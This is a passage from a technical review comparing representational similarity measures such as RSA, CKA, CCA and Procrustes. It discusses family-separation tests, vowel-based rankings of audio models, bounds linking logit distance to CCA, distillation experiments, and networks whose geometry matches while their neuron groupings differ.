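The expanded version gives similar values for these four and adds CKA, at 3.91, and two forms of CCA, at 1.55 and 1.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that measures allowing more flexible alignments separate families less well. This clearly holds for regression and CCA, but soft matching's lead over Procrustes is less certain because it almost vanishes in the AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the similarities, while d′ also depends on their scale, so converting a similarity to an angle can change its d′ without changing which pairs are more similar.

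The test assumes that networks from the same family should have similar representations and networks from different families should not. Wu and colleagues admit that this assumption is based on human intuition, and that different families may sometimes converge on the same representation. A measure that correctly detected such convergence would score lower on the test.

Their own results suggest that this can happen. The expanded version combines all the measures into one network of similarities, which raises d′ to 12.42. In the combined result, self-supervised convolutional networks, which learn without labels, group more closely with self-supervised transformers than with convolutional networks trained on labels. So how a network learned can matter more than its design. Part of the high d′ may come from how the measures are combined, since the method strengthens links between near neighbors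 and so tends to sharpen any clusters.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* repeats the test with brain scans of four people who viewed 1,000 photographs. A good measure should match the same visual region across people and separate different regions. RSA, CKA and soft matching again did better than more flexible alignments. Visual regions are a better-supported target than model families because they come from anatomy and earlier functional studies.

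### Ranking audio representations against a known answer

In their study of vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski also compared RSA, CKA and Procrustes. With each measure, they ranked their 27 audio representations by how closely each reproduced the distances between vowels on a plane defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They then compared the three rankings.

| Rank correlation between | All 27 | 16 without controls | Those 16, English only |
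|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first column comes partly from easy cases. Eleven of the 27 cases were controls: nine networks with random weights, and an image model that had never processed speech, run in two ways. Any reasonable measure should put these below the trained speech models. The measures agreed noticeably less on the trained speech models alone, which are the ones researchers usually want to compare.

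Pre-trained speech and audio models scored higher than simple spectral features on all three measures, by similar margins. As a percentage of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score, the margin was 9.4% for RSA, 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes. The choice of measure affected this margin less than the choice of vowels to compare.

Khaous and Wisniewski drew random sets of English vowels and compared the resulting rankings of the 16 representations. Rankings from two sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.84, so the choice of vowels changed the order less than switching between RSA and Procrustes, which gave a correlation of 0.64. With only five vowels in each set, the correlation fell to 0.31. The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of measure for the size of the effect, but it mattered more for the ranking only when there were few vowels.

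The choice of layer also matters, because reporting each network's best layer gives deeper networks more chances at a high score. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this practice accounted for 46% of the trained models' reported advantage. Chance calibration corrects a similar problem.

The study's version of the Procrustes method first reduced the representations to two dimensions to match the vowel plane. The Bures formula does not need this step, so the results may not carry over to the full shape distance. The reference covers only one property of speech, and a representation could reproduce that property poorly and still be useful.

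### Similar outputs, different representations

All these tests assume that some geometric measure could track function. A deeper objection is that geometric similarity and functional similarity don't always go together. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this for the last layer of classifiers and language models. Such a model turns an input x into an embedding vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each label or word y. The inner product f(x) · g(y) is the logit of y, and the model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits.

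If two models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear transformation turns one model's embeddings into the other's. The shape distance between them can still be large, because stretching the embeddings along one direction and shrinking the label vectors along it by the same factor leaves every logit unchanged. Network B and its stretched copy (u, 10v) could therefore have identical outputs, although θ* between them is 39.3°.

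When the probabilities are only almost the same, even the linear relation can fail. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by construction:

1. Arrange the embeddings in clusters, one for each label, and point each label's vector toward its cluster.
2. Build a second model in which the clusters and their label vectors have swapped places. A suitable swap ensures that no linear transformation turns one set of embeddings into the other.
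3. Lengthen the label vectors in both models. Each becomes more confident in the same correct labels, so their probabilities converge, but the embeddings don't move.

The paper measures how much the outputs differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are equal. As the label vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA between the embeddings stayed at about 0.001.

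Trained networks sometimes show a similar rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two neurons in the last layer. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, but a mean CCA of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the two classifiers' outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar outputs and more similar representations, so extreme cases may be less common in large models.

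### When similar outputs do guarantee similar representations

The KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely labels. Reducing a label's probability from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes the divergence, but it lowers the natural logarithm of the probability by 6.9. Distances that account for such changes give better guarantees.

The 2025 paper already contains such a guarantee. It defines a distance ε between two models' log-probabilities and proves that a dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Nε, where N is the number of neurons in the last layer. This dissimilarity is one minus NBS, although the paper doesn't use that name. It is computed after a linear transformation turns the embeddings into differences between log-probabilities, with each column rescaled to a variance of 1. The bound is loose. For the two classifiers with different truck clusters,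 ε is about 1.55, so the bound is about 6, but one minus NBS can never exceed 1.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a simpler result. Let d² be the squared difference between the two models' logits, added up over labels and averaged over inputs, after centering the logits for each input. Let μ be the Nth largest eigenvalue of the covariance of one model's logits, which is the variance in the weakest direction that its last layer can produce. Then

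mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Nμ)

With 50 neurons, μ = 0.1 and d² = 1, the mean CCA is at least 0.8. The result holds because logits are linear functions of the embeddings and invertible linear transformations don't change CCA, so comparing the embeddings is equivalent to comparing the logits.

A small KL divergence also limits d², but only if no label's probability falls below some value τ. The limit is

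d² ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) · KL

In a language model that chooses among 50,000 words or word pieces, τ can't be more than 1/50,000. The factor in front of the KL divergence is then at least 23 million, so the limit is useless in practice.

The difference matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The usual method minimizes the KL divergence between their outputs. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with minimizing the difference between their logits. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, students trained either way classified about 48% to 49% of images correctly, but their mean CCA with the teacher was 0.52 for the usual method and 0.77 for the logit method.

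In a test with pictures of birds, the teacher's last layer also encoded 33 attributes, such as the color of the crest. A linear classifier could identify these attributes from the usual students only slightly better than by guessing. It did better with the best logit students, but its accuracy was still 17 percentage points lower than with the teacher. However, the logit students were somewhat worse at naming the birds.

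This only partly answers the objection. It covers only the last layer, and extending it to earlier layers would require new theory. It also concerns mean CCA, which can be 1 even when the Procrustes distance is large. For the logits themselves, the Procrustes distance P is bounded, with P/√M at most d, because the best alignment can't leave a larger gap than no alignment. No such bound follows for the layer that produces the logits, because the label vectors can cancel a stretch in that layer and leave the logits unchanged.

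### The same geometry with different neurons

Conversely, two populations can have nearly the same geometry but differ in how responses are distributed across their neurons. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* tests this with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Half were trained normally. The others had an extra training objective that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond more alike, so they formed distinct specialized groups. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

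| | Normal training | Specialist neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with normal networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with normal networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² with normal networks | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how neurons are grouped | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first three rows show no statistically significant difference across 20 seeds. The fourth uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances among neurons in one network with the pattern among neurons in the other. Its large drop is unsurprising because the extra objective changed this pattern.

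The last row is more important because it concerns behavior. A small Procrustes distance guarantees similar linear readouts only on the probe inputs, which did not include blurred digits. The difference is small, at 3.6 percentage points, and both kinds of network did badly on the task, so this is modest evidence that the grouping of neurons affects function.

The same paper selected small groups of neurons from recordings of the mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum when compared with the full population using RSA, CKA and Procrustes. The scores stayed high whether the chosen neurons covered the full range of response types or came from a few clusters of similar neurons. A nearest-neighbor classifier was more sensitive to the choice. In one set of recordings, its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons came from a few clusters.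 The paper didn't test soft matching, which compares individual neurons and might have detected the difference.
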